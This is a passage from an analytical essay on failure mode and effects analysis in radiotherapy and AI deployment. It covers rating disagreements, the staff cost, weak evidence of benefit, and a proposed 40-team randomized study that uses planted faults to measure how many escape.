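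Kim and colleagues compared their clinic's records with ratings from a published expert consensus. The experts' ratings corresponded to dose-calculation errors in about 0.15% of plans, with about 2% of those errors going undetected. The clinic's estimates were 0.5% and 6%. Kim and colleagues consider the difference in frequency real, but with only ten recorded errors, the difference in detection could be due to chance.

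For wrongly drawn outlines, the clinic's ratings for occurrence and detection were both 10, while the experts had given 6 and 5. The clinic had recorded even trivial mistakes, with a typical severity of about 2, whereas the experts had assumed a severity of 6.2. Multiplying the three ratings gives almost the same risk priority number for the clinic (10 × 10 × 2 = 200) and the experts (6 × 5 × 6.2 = 186), so comparing only those numbers would have hidden the disagreement.

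A detection rating also means little without a list of the checks it covers. Kim and colleagues cite a study of incident reports in which physicists' plan review caught 38% of the events that reached it. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites two other studies, in which the figures were 63% and 67%. All three results would correspond to a rating of 10, the worst possible. In one of those studies, plan review combined with several other checks caught 97% of errors, and the 3% missed corresponds to a rating of 6.

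Teams often have to estimate the effect of a check before they can measure it. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, a group estimated how well each quality check would work. They assumed that a "very effective" check would still miss 20% of the failures that previously went undetected. If a type of failure went undetected 10% of the time (a rating of 7), adding such a check would reduce this to 2% (a rating of 5) and lower the risk priority number by 29%. That reduction comes from the group's assumption, so a company shouldn't report it as evidence that the check works.

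### What the analysis costs and what it achieves

This kind of analysis takes a lot of staff time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, averaged figures from published hospital studies and, as Westgard reports, found that a typical FMEA took eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours in total. Gilmore and Rowbottom needed only 29.5 hours, but they cite a study that took 258 hours and listed 409 failures.

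The lung centre saved time because one physicist drafted the process map and the first 34 failures. The team removed two and added four, so 32 of the final 36 came from one person. The list still missed about the same share of reported incidents as the others. The studies are too different to show that extra meetings are a waste, and they don't show that a longer analysis finds more of the important failures either. For an AI system, the team also has to spend time after the first analysis, because it must reopen rows whenever a supplier changes the model.

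It is unclear how much harm this work prevents. Schmitt and colleagues describe their 2026 version of the ML FMEA as "a proven, practice-driven methodology", but in the abstract they mention no comparison group and no measured fall in failures. Their examples from self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots can show that engineers can use the method, but a company that spent the same hours on something else might have prevented just as many failures.

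Sebin and Karaman Sebin reach a similar conclusion about healthcare AI more broadly. They cite a 2026 review that identified 77 organisational frameworks for governing AI, found that many had limited real-world applicability, and called for research on their effects. Evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients "remains limited", they write, and they make no exception for their own five-stage scheme.

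One recent study, *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026), did measure an outcome. Goruslu used AI, with human oversight, to trace old defects at a large software company to the human errors behind them, and gave engineers feedback. Afterwards the number of defects fell relative to the amount of work. Like FMEA, this method traces defects to their origin, but it starts from defects that have already occurred. Goruslu calls the link to fewer defects tentative because there was no control group. The engineers might have moved on to easier work, or become slower to record a defect once they knew someone would trace it back to them.

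People who use FMEA can reasonably reply to demands for better evidence that serious harm is rare, so a trial would have to be very large to measure a reduction in it. Suppose one AI system in 100 causes serious harm in a year, and the analysis cuts this to one in 200. A trial would need about 4,700 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that organisations shouldn't put off safeguards until somebody knows how often harm occurs, and it would be strange to leave a known gap open while waiting for such a trial.

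The table is also useful as a record of assumptions. Shebl and colleagues doubt the ratings but still consider FMEA helpful for mapping and understanding a process. One team predicted that staff would rarely fail to notice the wrong lymph nodes, which was badly wrong for the doctors who took part. Researchers could test this prediction because the team had written it down, whereas an unwritten belief that "somebody would notice" is harder to disprove.

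This defence works only if somebody then tests the assumptions. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) report in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. A wrong rating in a finished table can then do damage, because it looks precise and so gives people a reason not to check. The rarity of harm also doesn't explain why there are so few comparisons of escapes, since escapes are common and researchers can produce them on purpose.

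### A study with 40 teams

The checklist study shows that a comparison with planted errors is practical. The study measured how well physicists and trainees reviewed automatically generated treatment plans with and without a checklist. The first checklist helped them find more errors, but they disliked its length. A much shorter version led to a similar improvement.

A study of stage-by-stage analysis could work in a similar way. Suppose 40 teams each receive a copy of the same AI system, such as the bank's complaint summariser, and 96 hours of staff time to improve its checks. The organisers randomly choose 20 teams to begin with a stage-by-stage analysis and spend their remaining hours on the gaps it reveals. The other 20 divide their hours between testing and repairs as they see fit. Every team needs the same number of hours because otherwise the study might show only that extra work helps.

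The organisers then plant 60 faults in each copy, spread across all stages, and count how many escape. The people who write the faults should not see the teams' tables, and they should base many of them on real incidents, including omissions and delays. The test also needs cases without faults, so that a team can't do well by rejecting everything. Whoever counts the escapes and false alarms should not know which teams did the analysis.

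The number of teams matters more than the number of faults, since one team's 60 results all depend on the same people and checks. Suppose 40% of faults escape the ordinary teams and 30% escape the teams that did the analysis, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among the teams in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 10² ≈ 16 teams.

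Having 20 teams in each group leaves room for a few to drop out. If the standard deviation were 15 points, each group would need 36 teams. The 40 teams would spend 3,840 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person, and the organisers would need time to prepare the system and the faults. A large AI company could spare the staff time for this.

The same study would also help answer the easier questions. Twenty independent tables for one system would give a much better measure of agreement than two. The organisers could count how many of the 60 planted faults each team had anticipated in its table. If the teams also recorded a predicted miss rate for every check beforehand, the organisers could compare it with the actual rate.

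No customer would depend on the test system, so the study couldn't measure harm directly. Fewer escapes would still be encouraging, although a real company might find more faults and not repair them. If the analysis didn't reduce escapes even with willing teams and a protected budget, its users would need some other reason to expect it to reduce harm.

The organisers could run a second round a few months later with a newer version of the language model, different planted faults and another ten hours for every team. Teams with a good table should know which rows to reopen, while the others would have to work out again which of their tests still apply. If the written record is as valuable as its defenders say, the difference between the groups should be larger than in the first round.
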